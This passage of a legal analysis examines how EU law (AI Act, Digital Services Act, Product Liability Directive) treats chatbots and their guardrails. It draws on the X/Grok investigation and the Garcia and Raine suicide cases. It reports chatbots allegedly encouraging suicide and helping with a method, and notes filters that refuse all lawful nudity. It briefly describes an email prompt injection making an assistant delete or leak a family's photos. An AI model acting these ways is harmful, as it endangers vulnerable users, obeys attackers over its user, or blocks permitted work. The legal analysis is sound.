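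A chatbot can come under these duties as part of a platform that the Commission has designated, as Grok does in X, or in its own right, a possibility that recital 32 of the AI Omnibus expressly mentions. To qualify in its own right, it would need enough users and would also have to be an online platform or a search engine. A private chat is not an online platform because it does not spread users' material to the public, but a chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine. Grok's total of 83.5 million users does not show whether it has enough, because only users in the EU count.

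The table shows how the two laws divide the work.

| Service | Does the AI Act ban apply? | Duty to assess systemic risks | AI Act supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudification app built on another company's model | Yes | Not normally | National authority |
| Chatbot from the company that developed its model | Yes | Only if designated | AI Office |
| Chatbot embedded in a very large platform | Yes | Yes, through the platform | AI Office |
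| Very large platform without a generator | No | Yes | None |

When a chatbot is embedded in a very large platform, the platform's risk assessment, countermeasures and audit under the Digital Services Act are the "first point of entry" for examining the AI. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. If both laws lead to fines for the same conduct, the authorities must keep the total proportionate. They can use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, which could slow an investigation of a chatbot under both.

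### The investigation of X

X's risk reports show how this arrangement can fail. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual reports X had published assessed Grok. In one, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a low risk. X treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking users' ages and limiting children's access, which does little for a child whose photo somebody else uploads.

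Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a system related to it. This is convincing for the version built into X, since users could call on it in the middle of a public conversation. If platforms could leave such a tool out of their assessments, the AI Office would start its examination of the tool from a report that does not mention it.

The European Commission is investigating X over Grok under the Digital Services Act, and the case was still open when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026. Musk is challenging a separate €120 million fine that X received for breaking transparency rules, and the United States has announced that it will join him, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

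Such investigations can take years. In April 2024, the European Commission opened proceedings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It reached preliminary findings on 3 December 2026 (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can now inspect the file and reply before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

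Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban before it had enforced its existing rules. She has a point about X, because the Digital Services Act already required the platform to reduce the risk, and the new ban does not cover pictures that Grok made almost a year before the ban began to apply. But a small nudification site has no duty to assess systemic risks, and removing pictures from a platform does not stop the site from making more. The ban fills that gap if the authorities can find the operators.

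### Free expression

The bans restrict what people can make, even if they never show it to anyone. In recital 14, the European Union accepts that this interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. It argues that the interference is justified by the rights of the people depicted, including their dignity and private life, and by the limits on the bans. The ban on intimate images covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people who have not consented, and only where the AI increases nudity or explicitness. Providers of general systems have to take only reasonable and adequate measures.

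This is a good answer for the prohibited images. A satirist can still draw a minister naked as a cartoon, and it is hard to see what political point requires a lifelike fake. But the ban has no exception for realistic satire, and labelling the picture as AI-generated does not make it legal.

The recital does not cover lawful pictures that a filter blocks by mistake or as a precaution. A provider risks a fine of 7% of its turnover if its filter is too weak, but faces no penalty under Article 5 for blocking too much. Because a generator often cannot tell whether a face belongs to a real person or whether that person has consented, the easiest way to comply is to refuse all nudity. A painter who wants a nude study of an invented model may therefore find no hosted generator that will produce it, even though the request is legal. The Digital Services Act generally entitles users to reasons and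 a way to complain when a social network removes a post, but those rights probably do not extend to a generator's refusal to produce an image.

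## Whether a chatbot and its guardrails are products, and which harms count

A person hurt by a chatbot may turn to the Product Liability Directive for compensation, because a fine under the AI Act does not go to her. Before a court considers whether a failed guardrail was a defect, it has to decide whether the chatbot or guardrail is a product, whether the Directive covers her kind of damage, and whether the product is recent enough for the new rules to apply.

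### Software, services and information

The adopted text of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines a product as any movable item, including software. It does not define software, but recital 13 gives operating systems, apps and AI systems as examples. Software counts whether the customer installs it, uses it through the cloud or rents it as an online service. It can also be free, as long as a company supplies it in the course of business.

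Information is not a product, so the Directive does not apply to the content of e-books and media files, or to mere source code. It does not apply to services as such either, except for *related services*. A related service is a digital service without which a product could not perform one or more of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system (recital 17). It counts as a component of the product if the manufacturer supplies or authorises it. A *component* is any item, tangible or not, that is part of a product or connected with it.

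The talking bear is therefore an easy case. Its language model may run on a remote server, but the bear cannot talk without it, so the model is a component whether a court calls it software or a service. A chatbot on a website is not part of a physical product, so a court has to decide whether the company supplies software, which the Directive covers, or uses software to provide a service, which the Directive does not cover.

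### Who uses the chatbot

The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to draw this line. The institute is an independent non-profit that proposes legal reforms. Seven law professors wrote the paper, which does not bind any court, and they call their main proposal tentative.

They compare software to a car. Someone who buys a car uses a product, while someone who takes a taxi receives a service, even if the cars are identical. Software is likewise a product if a company releases it for others to use, and part of a service if the company mainly uses it on their behalf. They suggest four criteria for deciding who the user is, which the table applies to two of their examples.

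| Criterion | Companion chatbot | Content moderation on a social network |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses this software for the task? | The person chatting | The network |
| Who decides when and how often it runs? | The person chatting | The network |
| Who enters the prompts or other input? | The person chatting | Mostly the network |
| Which human mainly checks the output? | The person chatting | The network's staff, if anyone |

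In the paper's example, a lonely man asks a companion chatbot for advice, and it strongly suggests suicide as a solution to his problems. He attempts suicide and is severely injured. The European Law Institute treats this chatbot as a product, which is the first and most straightforward of its three routes to liability.

The criteria should also work for AI agents that plan their own steps. In the paper, the owner of a self-driving car is still its user even though the car drives itself, so autonomy alone does not turn a product into a service.

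The fourth criterion is human oversight, so an automatic output filter should not count towards it. A pharmacist's approval of each order does count, and it makes the online pharmacy's ordering look more like a service. Adding this good safeguard might therefore take the pharmacy outside the Directive.

The software company that built the assistant would gain little from this. In another of the paper's examples, a hospital uses an AI system that misses a patient's cancer. The hospital provides a service, but the system is still a product when determining its developer's liability. Similarly, an injured customer could claim against the software company under the Directive and against the pharmacy under ordinary national law.

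### Bad advice and the *Krone* judgment

A chatbot's manufacturer could argue that its software worked and only the information was wrong. The best precedent for this argument is *Krone*, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *An article in a printed newspaper that provides inaccurate health advice* (2021). An Austrian newspaper recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and mistakenly told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction.

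The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The advice was a service, the newspaper was only its medium, and the mistake was unrelated to the newspaper's own characteristics. The reader could still sue on other grounds, such as fault.

The European Law Institute would limit *Krone* to information that software merely displays. It adapts the horseradish case to a social network, where a user posts the recipe with a time of eight hours instead of eight minutes. The information exclusion applies if the network's AI system only shows the post. It does not apply if the system itself writes the wrong recipe from several sources, or if many users have posted the correct time but the system has wrongly learned to select the longest one.

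This distinction is convincing because the function of a chatbot's software is to produce answers, while a newspaper's paper and ink work the same way whatever is printed on them. But the Directive excludes information without specifying who or what produced it, so the Court of Justice could still extend *Krone* to generated advice.

Many chatbots also search the web, and one that copies a dangerous recipe word for word falls between the paper's examples. The injured person could argue that the output filter should have caught the recipe and that its failure to do so was a software fault, much like the selection error. The manufacturer could reply that any website can install a filter, so accepting this argument would remove most of the exclusion. That reply is stronger for a site that only hosts recipes than for a chatbot that chose one and presented it as an answer.

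### Software behind a service and the *Veedfald* judgment

The institute's second route applies when a company provides a genuine service with software it made itself. It relies on the Court of Justice's 2001 judgment in *Veedfald*. In 1990 Henning Veedfald was about to receive a kidney from his brother. Staff prepared the kidney by flushing it with a fluid, but the fluid was defective, an artery became blocked, and the kidney was unusable.

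Another hospital had made the fluid. The Danish district that owned both hospitals argued that the fluid had never left its control, so it had never put it into circulation. The court rejected this argument. The claim concerned a defective product used in a service, and it did not matter whether the hospital had made the fluid or bought it. A patient has to enter the hospital's sphere of control to receive the treatment. The new Directive expressly counts a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer.

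The European Law Institute applies this reasoning to a social network whose moderation system shows a user only negative posts. The user becomes depressed and attempts suicide. Moderation may be part of the network's service, but the network also developed the moderation software and could be liable as its manufacturer.

The paper admits that this may go too far. The hospital could have bought the kidney fluid separately from another supplier, while a moderation algorithm is closely tied to the service around it. The Court of Justice would have to decide whether *Veedfald* still applies when the algorithm and the service are so hard to separate. It might also consider whether the software's particular risk affected the victim directly.

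The third route starts from the app that people use to reach a service. The app is clearly software, and the online service behind it might be a "related service", which would make it a component of the app. The literal definition of a related service fits very well, because most such apps do nothing useful without the service. But if the Court of Justice accepted this route, almost any digital service could come under the Directive as soon as its provider released an app, and the exclusion of services would have little effect online. The European Law Institute itself asks whether the idea is too far-fetched.

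### Four guardrails

The same guardrail can have a different legal status depending on how a company supplies it.

| Guardrail | Likely status | Possible defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into a model | Part of the model, which is software | Developers of the chatbot and the model |
| Filter rented as an online service | Software and a component of the chatbot | Chatbot developer and filter vendor |
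| Free open-source guard model, released outside commercial activity | Outside the Directive | Only a manufacturer that builds it into a product |
| Filter that a company builds for its own service | Product, if *Veedfald* applies | That company, as the filter's manufacturer |

It is unclear whether trained refusals are a component under the AI Act. This rarely matters for product liability, because an injured person can treat the whole chatbot as the product. If the chatbot's developer rents the model from another company, the model is a component, and the model's developer may be liable too.

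A rented filter counts as software under the four criteria, because the chatbot's developer chooses it, decides when to call it and sends it the text to check. Software can be a component without being a related service, so the filter could be a component even if its vendor successfully argued that it is not a related service on the ground that the chatbot can still answer without it. A vendor that employs people to read flagged messages would have a better argument that it provides a service.

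Open-source software is exempt if it is supplied outside a commercial activity. According to recital 14, non-profit organisations generally supply it that way, and putting software in a public repository does not by itself place it on the market. The exemption ends if the supplier charges a price, or asks for personal data and uses it for more than improving security, compatibility or interoperability. The recital does not mention a large company that gives away a guard model to attract customers to its paid cloud service. A licence that forbids certain uses could also prevent the exemption from applying, because the recital describes free and open-source software as software that anyone may freely use, change and share.

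If the toy company builds an exempt guard model into its bear, the company is liable for the model's defects, not the volunteers who wrote it. A parent who downloads the same model and runs it on a home computer has no claim against the volunteers under the Directive.

When a chatbot's developer builds its own filter, the filter is part of the chatbot. The rule on own use matters for companies that provide genuine services. Suppose a clinic builds a filter to sort patients' messages for its nurses, and the filter discards an urgent message as spam. The clinic's filter is closer to the kidney fluid than a moderation algorithm is, because the clinic could have bought such a filter and the nurses' work is clearly separate from it.

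The clinic could not avoid liability by paying a contractor to design the filter, because a company that has a product designed or manufactured also counts as its manufacturer. If the clinic bought a finished filter, the vendor would be the manufacturer. The European Law Institute cites a 2011 judgment on a defective heated mattress that injured a patient during surgery. The hospital was not liable under the product rules because another company had made the mattress.

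### Which harms count

The Directive compensates only damage suffered by natural persons, so a company cannot claim for its own loss if an AI agent deletes its files. The injured person need not have bought or used the product. Article 6 limits compensation to certain kinds of damage.

| Kind of damage | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm | Ordinary distress or anxiety |
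| Property | Private property and property for mixed use | The defective product itself, and property used only for work |
| Data | Destruction or corruption of private data | Data also used for work, and all leaks |
| Other losses | Costs that follow from the damage above, such as medical bills and lost income | Purely financial loss, privacy infringement and discrimination on their own |

Psychological harm will matter most for companion chatbots. Under recital 21, it counts only if it is medically recognised and certified, affects the person's general health and could require treatment. The European Law Institute points out that this may be narrower than the harm some national laws recognise. A user who develops clinical depression after months with a manipulative chatbot could claim, but one who only feels lonelier could not. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law,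 so the same injury may lead to a larger award in one country than in another.

The Directive restricts claims for lost data more than claims for damaged property. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant delete a family's photographs. The family can claim the cost of recovering them, but if a free backup exists there may be no material loss to compensate. If the mother is a photographer who also uses the pictures to advertise her business, the Directive does not cover their deletion at all. She could still claim for a camera she uses both at home and at work if a defective product destroyed it.

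If the instruction makes the assistant send the photographs to a stranger, the leak alone gives the family no claim under the Directive, because the files are still intact. Many of the attacks that prompt-injection defences are meant to stop are leaks of this kind. A manufacturer may therefore owe nothing under these rules when its filter fails to prevent a leak, but may face a claim if the filter lets an attacker erase the files.

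A leak can still lead to damage that the Directive covers. If the women's refuge assistant reveals a resident's address and her former partner injures her, her claim is for an injury, not just a loss of privacy. Recital 24 does not rule out this claim, because it provides only that privacy infringements do not trigger liability "by themselves". She would still have to prove that the defect caused the injury.

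For the leak itself, a victim can turn to several other laws:

- The General Data Protection Regulation provides compensation for infringements of data protection rules, and separate rules cover privacy in electronic communications. A leak does not automatically prove an infringement.
- The victim may have a contract claim against the company that supplied the assistant.
- National negligence law may apply, including where the company breached duties under the AI Act.
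- Article 54 of the Digital Services Act provides compensation when an online service breaches that law.

Negligence law differs between member states. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to harmonise some rules on evidence and proof in these cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The American comparison

US courts have had to apply product rules written mainly for tangible goods to software. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google in a federal court in Florida, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 Judge Conway refused to dismiss her product liability claims. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the judge treated the app as a product for claims about its defects, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app".

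Some of Garcia's complaints were about content, including the characters' remarks about suicide. The court still let the claims proceed, reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, according to passages quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

The ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* distinguishes an app's design from its words, while the European Law Institute distinguishes generated information from displayed information. A claim about a missing self-harm filter would probably succeed at this stage under either test. The results could differ if a well-guarded chatbot encouraged suicide in a single sentence. Under *Garcia*, the company could argue that the complaint was only about words. Under the Institute's test, the sentence would still be the software's own output,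 and the court would then ask whether the chatbot was defective.

*Garcia* is a limited precedent even in the United States because it was an early ruling by one trial judge, who had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. In January 2026 the companies agreed "in principle" to settle several such cases (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The settlements included suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, and the court documents did not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026).

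The Florida court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No jury had decided whether the app was defective. A Los Angeles jury has since found Meta and YouTube liable for the defective or negligent design of their platforms, but that case concerned social media, not a chatbot.

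### Older software and later updates

The 1985 directive, which still governs products from before 9 December 2026, does not mention software, so a person injured by an older chatbot may first have to persuade a court that the chatbot is a product. The directive also covers property damage only above €500 and has no separate category for data.

An update can bring older software under the new rules only if it is a *substantial modification*. Product safety law may set its own threshold. Where it does not, Article 4(18) of the Directive requires the update to change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. The update must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. Under recital 40, the modified software counts as reaching the market on the day of the change. The recital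 applies the same rule to an AI system that changes substantially because it keeps learning.

Suppose a company launched a companion chatbot in 2025. If the company fixes a bug or improves the self-harm filter in 2027, the old directive still applies, because neither change increases the risk. If it unexpectedly gives the chatbot control of users' door locks, the new rules almost certainly apply from then on. Removing the self-harm filter would clearly increase the risk and would probably change the chatbot's performance, since the chatbot would answer messages it used to block. Replacing the underlying model is harder to classify, because the new model may perform very differently without being more dangerous.

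The Directive also does not specify what happens when a new customer signs up in 2027 for an unchanged chatbot launched in 2025. For a physical product, a court can ask when the company first supplied that item. But all users of an online chatbot may share the same running software, so a court could treat the 2025 launch as the only relevant date.

### Late national laws

Many member states will probably miss the 9 December 2026 deadline for putting the Directive into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands had bills in parliament and aimed to adopt them in the autumn.

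More recent information covers only some countries. According to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), Austria published a draft on 23 October but had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Bulgaria had not submitted its draft to parliament by 27 November.

The delay matters because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. In a country without the new law, a person injured by a chatbot launched on 10 December would generally have to sue under the existing national rules. Once the deadline has passed, courts must interpret those rules in light of the Directive's wording and purpose, which could help her argue that software is a product. This duty is less likely to help with deleted photographs if national law has no rule on lost data. Bulgaria's draft would apply the new rules retroactively to products that reach the market after 8 December.

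## When a guardrail's failure is a defect

Once a court accepts that a chatbot is a product and that the Directive covers the user's injury, it must decide whether the product was defective. Manufacturers are liable only for injuries caused by a defect. Defects are hard to identify in guardrails, because even the best filters miss some harmful messages while working as their developers intended.

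### The test in Article 7

Under Article 7(1) of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that EU or national law requires. This expectation is judged by the standard of the public at large, so a user who trusted a chatbot completely is not entitled to more safety than anyone else. Recital 30 adds that the test concerns safety rather than fitness for use, so a chatbot is not defective merely because its answers are useless.

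Courts must consider all the circumstances. Article 7(2) lists nine, and the table applies the most relevant ones to guardrails.

| Factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Presentation | Advertising that promises to protect teenagers raises expectations |
| Foreseeable use | Children will ask a homework chatbot about other things |
| Ability to learn | A filter retrained on complaints about refusals may stop flagging real dangers |
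| Other products | An assistant will read emails that strangers have written |
| Time | The court judges the product as of the moment it left the manufacturer's control |
| Safety requirements | These include cybersecurity rules that affect safety |
| Needs of the intended users | A talking toy needs stricter limits than a programming tool |
| Protective purpose | A product that exists to prevent damage fails to do so |

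Under recital 31, foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as misuse caused by a lapse in concentration or by the predictable behaviour of children. Under the same recital, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A notice under the chat window that answers may be wrong therefore does little to protect a manufacturer from liability if its chatbot encourages self-harm.

Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The European Law Institute, citing the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, suggests that a potentially hazardous ability to learn could itself be the defect. If a filter learned to ignore warning signs, its manufacturer could not defend itself by showing that the filter worked well at launch.

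Time matters more for chatbots than for most products because the company behind a hosted chatbot can change it every day after release. As long as the company keeps that control, a court can judge the filter by the safety people could expect when the injury happened, even if the chatbot is several years old.

Breaking a safety rule can make a product defective, but the rule has to be relevant to the harm. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, gives the example of a diesel car that breaks clean-air rules and is later involved in an accident. The emissions have nothing to do with the accident, so the breach does not make the manufacturer liable for it. Likewise, incomplete paperwork would not make a talking toy bear defective, but a filter that lacks the robustness required by Article 15 of the AI Act might, once that duty applies to toys.

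Article 10 presumes a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury. Wagner cites recital 34 for the view that a breach of safety legislation creates no such presumption, but the recital's sentence on presumptions concerns recalls and similar interventions. Wagner argues more convincingly that a product can meet every safety rule and still be defective. The AI Act's requirements are too general and procedural to settle how safe a particular chatbot has to be.

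### The smoke-alarm argument

Article 7(2)(i) requires courts to consider, for a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", any failure to fulfil that purpose. Recital 33 gives the example of a smoke alarm. Without this provision, the manufacturer of an alarm that failed to sound could argue that the fire was dangerous and the alarm merely useless. The European Law Institute treats the provision as the one exception to the rule that a defect is a lack of safety, not of usefulness.

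A filter resembles a smoke alarm in this respect, because the danger comes from the model or the user and the filter only fails to stop it. An injured person could therefore argue as follows:

1. A guardrail is a product or a component of one.
2. Its very purpose is to prevent damage.
3. It let a harmful message through, so it failed to fulfil that purpose.
4. The law counts "any failure" of such a product.

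If this argument is correct, any miss that injures someone proves that the guardrail is defective. For the injured person, a filter that catches 99.9% of dangerous messages would be as defective as one that catches half.

#### Is prevention the product's very purpose?

Most filters count as products because software does. The manufacturer is more likely to dispute that the product's purpose is to prevent damage. People use a chatbot to talk, get advice or write, and Article 7(2)(i) refers to a product whose "very purpose" is prevention, not one that has a preventive feature. On this reading, the provision covers smoke alarms but not the chatbot as a whole.

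The injured person has two replies. First, Article 4(1) of the Directive defines a product as any movable item "even if integrated into, or inter-connected with, another movable", so a filter that runs as separate software inside the chatbot can still be a product with its own purpose. Second, the European Law Institute describes the new factors as covering specific product features intended to prevent harm. The first reply is closer to the text, but it does not help much with trained refusals, which are not a separate item. For those, the injured person would need the institute's wider reading.

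"Damage" in this provision presumably means the kinds of damage the Directive compensates, such as injury and the destruction of private data. Some filters, such as one that keeps a furniture shop's chatbot on the subject of furniture, are not meant to prevent any of these.

#### Is every miss a failure?

Few would call a vaccine that protects 95% of people defective because one vaccinated person fell ill, even though its purpose is to prevent disease. A filter's manufacturer could similarly argue that the filter's purpose is to reduce risk, and that a single miss is consistent with this purpose.

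This argument has some merit, but whether a guardrail has failed cannot depend on the manufacturer's wording alone. Otherwise, a smoke alarm labelled "reduces the risk of undetected fires" could never count as having failed. A court would do better to ask what the manufacturer led people to expect and what such a product can normally do. If the filter was supposed to recognise explicit statements of suicidal intent and missed one, it failed in the ordinary sense of the word.

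#### Does any failure amount to a defect?

The argument that every such failure is a defect does not hold, because Article 7(2) lists circumstances that a court must take into account, and the failure of a protective product is one of nine. Recital 33 uses the same language. If lawmakers had wanted every failure to be a defect, they could have said so in the definition in Article 7(1) or added a presumption to Article 10. The word "any" is better read as covering every type of failure, such as a miss, a delay or a loss of service, without determining how much weight each one has.

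The European Law Institute reaches the same result from the general standard, reasoning that the public is entitled to a certain level of safety, not absolute safety, and that software errors seem largely unavoidable. The injured person can argue that, under recital 30, expectations are especially high for products such as life-sustaining medical devices, and that a filter meant to keep suicidal users alive should be treated similarly. That is a good reason to require a low error rate but not a perfect filter, since even a pacemaker does not have to be perfect.

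#### From a defective filter to a defective chatbot

The argument also overlooks a condition in Article 8(1)(b), under which a component's manufacturer is liable only if the defective component made the whole product defective. If a vendor's filter misses a request that the model would normally refuse anyway, the chatbot may still be safe enough. The vendor would then escape liability even though its filter was poor.

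An injured person could have a simpler case against the chatbot's developer than against the vendor that made the faulty component. The end of Article 8(1) extends the developer's liability to any damage caused by a defective component that it integrated, and does not repeat the condition that the whole product be defective.

The smoke-alarm argument helps the injured person, although it does not create automatic liability. It means the manufacturer cannot dismiss the filter as an optional extra whose failure does not affect safety.

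### Filters sold separately and filters built in

Suppose a parent buys an app that monitors a child's conversations with chatbots and raises an alarm at signs of danger. Much like a smoke alarm, the app's only purpose is prevention, so Article 7(2)(i) clearly applies. The parent installed it without any chatbot company being involved, and Recital 36 allows a claim against the manufacturer of such an added component if the component is itself a product.

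If a chatbot's developer builds the same filter into its own service, it is open to dispute whether Article 7(2)(i) applies. A court would start with the safety of the chatbot as a whole and treat the filter as one of its characteristics. On paper, a filter sold separately is subject to a stricter test.

In practice the difference may be small. A seller of parental monitoring software has to explain why its only function failed, but the developer of a chatbot that talked a child into self-harm has to explain why its product encouraged the harm, which is worse. A vendor that sells filters to developers falls between the two. Its product is meant to prevent harm, but the vendor can rely on the condition in Article 8(1)(b), and it has a separate defence if the developer's design or instructions caused the defect.

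A stricter test for protective products might discourage companies from offering them, since a developer could avoid Article 7(2)(i) by installing no filter. But a public chatbot without any protection against encouraging suicide would be hard to defend under Article 7(1), especially when competitors have such protection. The stricter test is more likely to discourage small companies that sell only filters, since they could leave the market.

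### What standard fits a known error rate

A filter can fail because it does not work as its manufacturer intended. For example, a bug in Anthropic's early system let through part of an answer that the classifier had already flagged. A filter can also miss a message while working as intended, because its designers accepted a certain rate of misses.

Wagner's distinction between manufacturing and design defects helps here, although the Directive does not use these categories. To find a manufacturing defect, a court compares the item with the manufacturer's own specifications and need not ask whether anyone could have prevented the error. An exploding soda bottle is the classic example. A court could treat a bug like Anthropic's in much the same way. An ordinary miss by a filter looks more like a design defect. To find one, a court needs an outside standard for how good the filter should have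 been, for which there are four obvious candidates.

#### Rival products

A court could compare the filter with others on the market. In the tests by Waibl and colleagues, the best guard model caught about five times as many harmful prompts as Google's small ShieldGemma. A developer that relied on ShieldGemma alone to protect against self-harm would find that choice hard to justify.

Article 7(3) limits this comparison. A product is not defective "for the sole reason" that a better one exists or appears later. Otherwise every filter except the best would be defective, and each improvement would make the previous version defective. According to Recital 35, the rule is meant to protect consumer choice and innovation. Wagner reads it as suggesting that courts should judge a product from the manufacturer's position when it made its decisions. This reading fits later products well, but the rule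 also covers better products that were already available, so it does more than guard against hindsight.

The word "sole" still allows a court to consider comparisons with other products as evidence. If ten competitors had long used a cheap filter that catches twice as many dangerous messages, a court could take that into account when deciding what safety people were entitled to expect. But if every filter in the industry is poor, that does not show that poor filters are good enough.

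#### A feasible safer design

Wagner thinks courts cannot avoid weighing costs against benefits. People are not entitled to the maximum possible safety, and ordinary users have no particular expectations about error rates, so asking what the public may expect only restates the problem. A manufacturer should instead have adopted a safer design if

B < (n₀ − n₁) × L

where B is the extra cost of the safer design, n₀ and n₁ are the expected numbers of injuries with the current and the safer design, and L is the average loss per injury. B has to include the harmless messages that the safer filter would block.

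Suppose 1,000 messages a year come from users in serious danger. The current filter recognises 70% of them, and a better one would recognise 95% at an extra cost of €100,000. If one missed message in a hundred leads to a serious injury, the current filter's misses lead to three injuries a year, and the better one's would lead to 0.5. Preventing each injury would therefore cost €40,000. Few judges would consider that too expensive to prevent a life-threatening injury, so the chatbot would be defective on this test. All these figures are invented, and for a real chatbot the share of misses that lead to injury would probably be the hardest to establish.

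Courts disagree about whether they may weigh a product's risks against its benefits. According to Wagner, Germany's highest civil court has done so in design cases, while France's has refused to do so for medicines. The European Law Institute considers the issue open until the Court of Justice decides it. The institute notes that the Directive's wording may allow a court to find a defect without proof that a safer version was possible. The court would ask only whether the risk exists and whether people can reasonably expect it not to exist. The institute says this approach needs caution.

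For ordinary misses, Wagner's approach is better. The public may sensibly expect a chatbot not to encourage suicide, but that expectation doesn't help a judge decide between an error rate of 1% and 0.1%. But until the Court of Justice rules, the same filter could be defective in one country and not in another.

#### Human performance

A person often understands a message better than a filter does. It is fair to hold a filter to that human standard when software replaces a person, as when a pharmacy uses an AI assistant instead of a pharmacist to answer questions about doses. The standard fits a general chatbot less well, since no company could have people read every message before the model replies.

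Software also makes different mistakes from people. A filter might recognise more suicidal users than a trained counsellor would and still miss one whose message any adult would have understood. Because a defect is a property of the product, the overall error rate should matter more than one strange mistake. But the overall rate can hide a serious weakness, so a court should look at the error rate for the kind of conversation in which the claimant was hurt. If a filter catches 95% of dangerous messages in English but 40% in Estonian, a claimant who wrote in Estonian should be able to rely on the 40% figure.

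#### The provider's own claims

A company that advertises "round-the-clock protection for your child" raises the safety standard its product must meet, since presentation is one of the factors in Article 7(2). It can't lower that standard as easily by disclosing that the filter misses 5% of dangerous messages, because such a notice is a kind of warning, and warnings do not make a defective product safe.

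Published error rates are more useful in disputes between companies than against an injured user. If a vendor tells a developer that its filter works only in English, and the developer sells a chatbot in Greek, the developer's choice looks like the real problem. The injured user, who never saw the vendor's data sheet, can still claim that the chatbot was unsafe.

The main test should therefore be a comparison with a feasible safer design, and rival products and human performance can be evidence of what was feasible. Some scholars would call even this test too optimistic. Jean-Sébastien Borghetti, who later helped write the European Law Institute's paper, questioned in *How can Artificial Intelligence be Defective?* (2019) whether the concept of a defect suits AI at all. His doubt is reasonable for a single strange answer from a complex model, because such an answer is hard to compare with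 anything. It applies less to filters, because engineers can run two of them on the same messages and count the errors.

### A chatbot that encourages suicide late in a long conversation

Suppose a companion chatbot responds well to a lonely user's first messages. After several hours, it begins to agree with him that his life is not worth living. Its filter checks only one message at a time and does not react. He attempts suicide and is badly injured.

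The European Law Institute leaves it to national courts to decide whether people may expect a chatbot not to encourage suicide. In this case, courts should have little difficulty deciding that people may expect this, and the chatbot is very probably defective. Long conversations are the normal use of a companion chatbot, lonely people are among its intended users, and researchers have shown that models give fewer safe answers as a harmful conversation goes on. The developer could also have used a filter that examines whole conversations. Such filters make mistakes, but a false alarm that only displays a helpline number does very little harm.

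#### *Raine v. OpenAI*

American courts are already dealing with a case like this. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, according to Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the case as the first of its kind against the company.

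The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT had a design defect and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. It bases both claims on strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, and on negligence. It also brings claims for wrongful death and under California's unfair competition law. The parents say the chatbot isolated their son from the people close to him, helped him with the suicide method and offered to help write a note.

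The most important allegation for guardrails, reported by Fortune (2025), is that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement and session length before safety. If that is true, the classifier worked but the software failed to act on its result. An EU court could then identify a safer design without much technical argument, since the company already had the warning and only needed to use it.

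OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts dating from years before he first used it. Malik reports that OpenAI also relied on the teenager's "misuse" of the product and on limits to its liability.

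Under the Directive, the argument about earlier suicidal thoughts would concern causation, not whether the product was defective. The misuse argument looks weak, because it is predictable that a distressed teenager would talk to a chatbot about suicide. The hundred referrals show that one safeguard worked repeatedly, but they also suggest that the system had detected the danger many times, which makes it harder to explain why it let the conversations continue. A court would need the full transcripts to decide which of these points matters more.

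No verdict has settled these questions. On 3 February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) granted a petition to coordinate eight cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, and added four further cases. OpenAI supported the petition and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all twelve until a judge took over the joint proceeding. Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the cases concern GPT-4o and will proceed in San Francisco.

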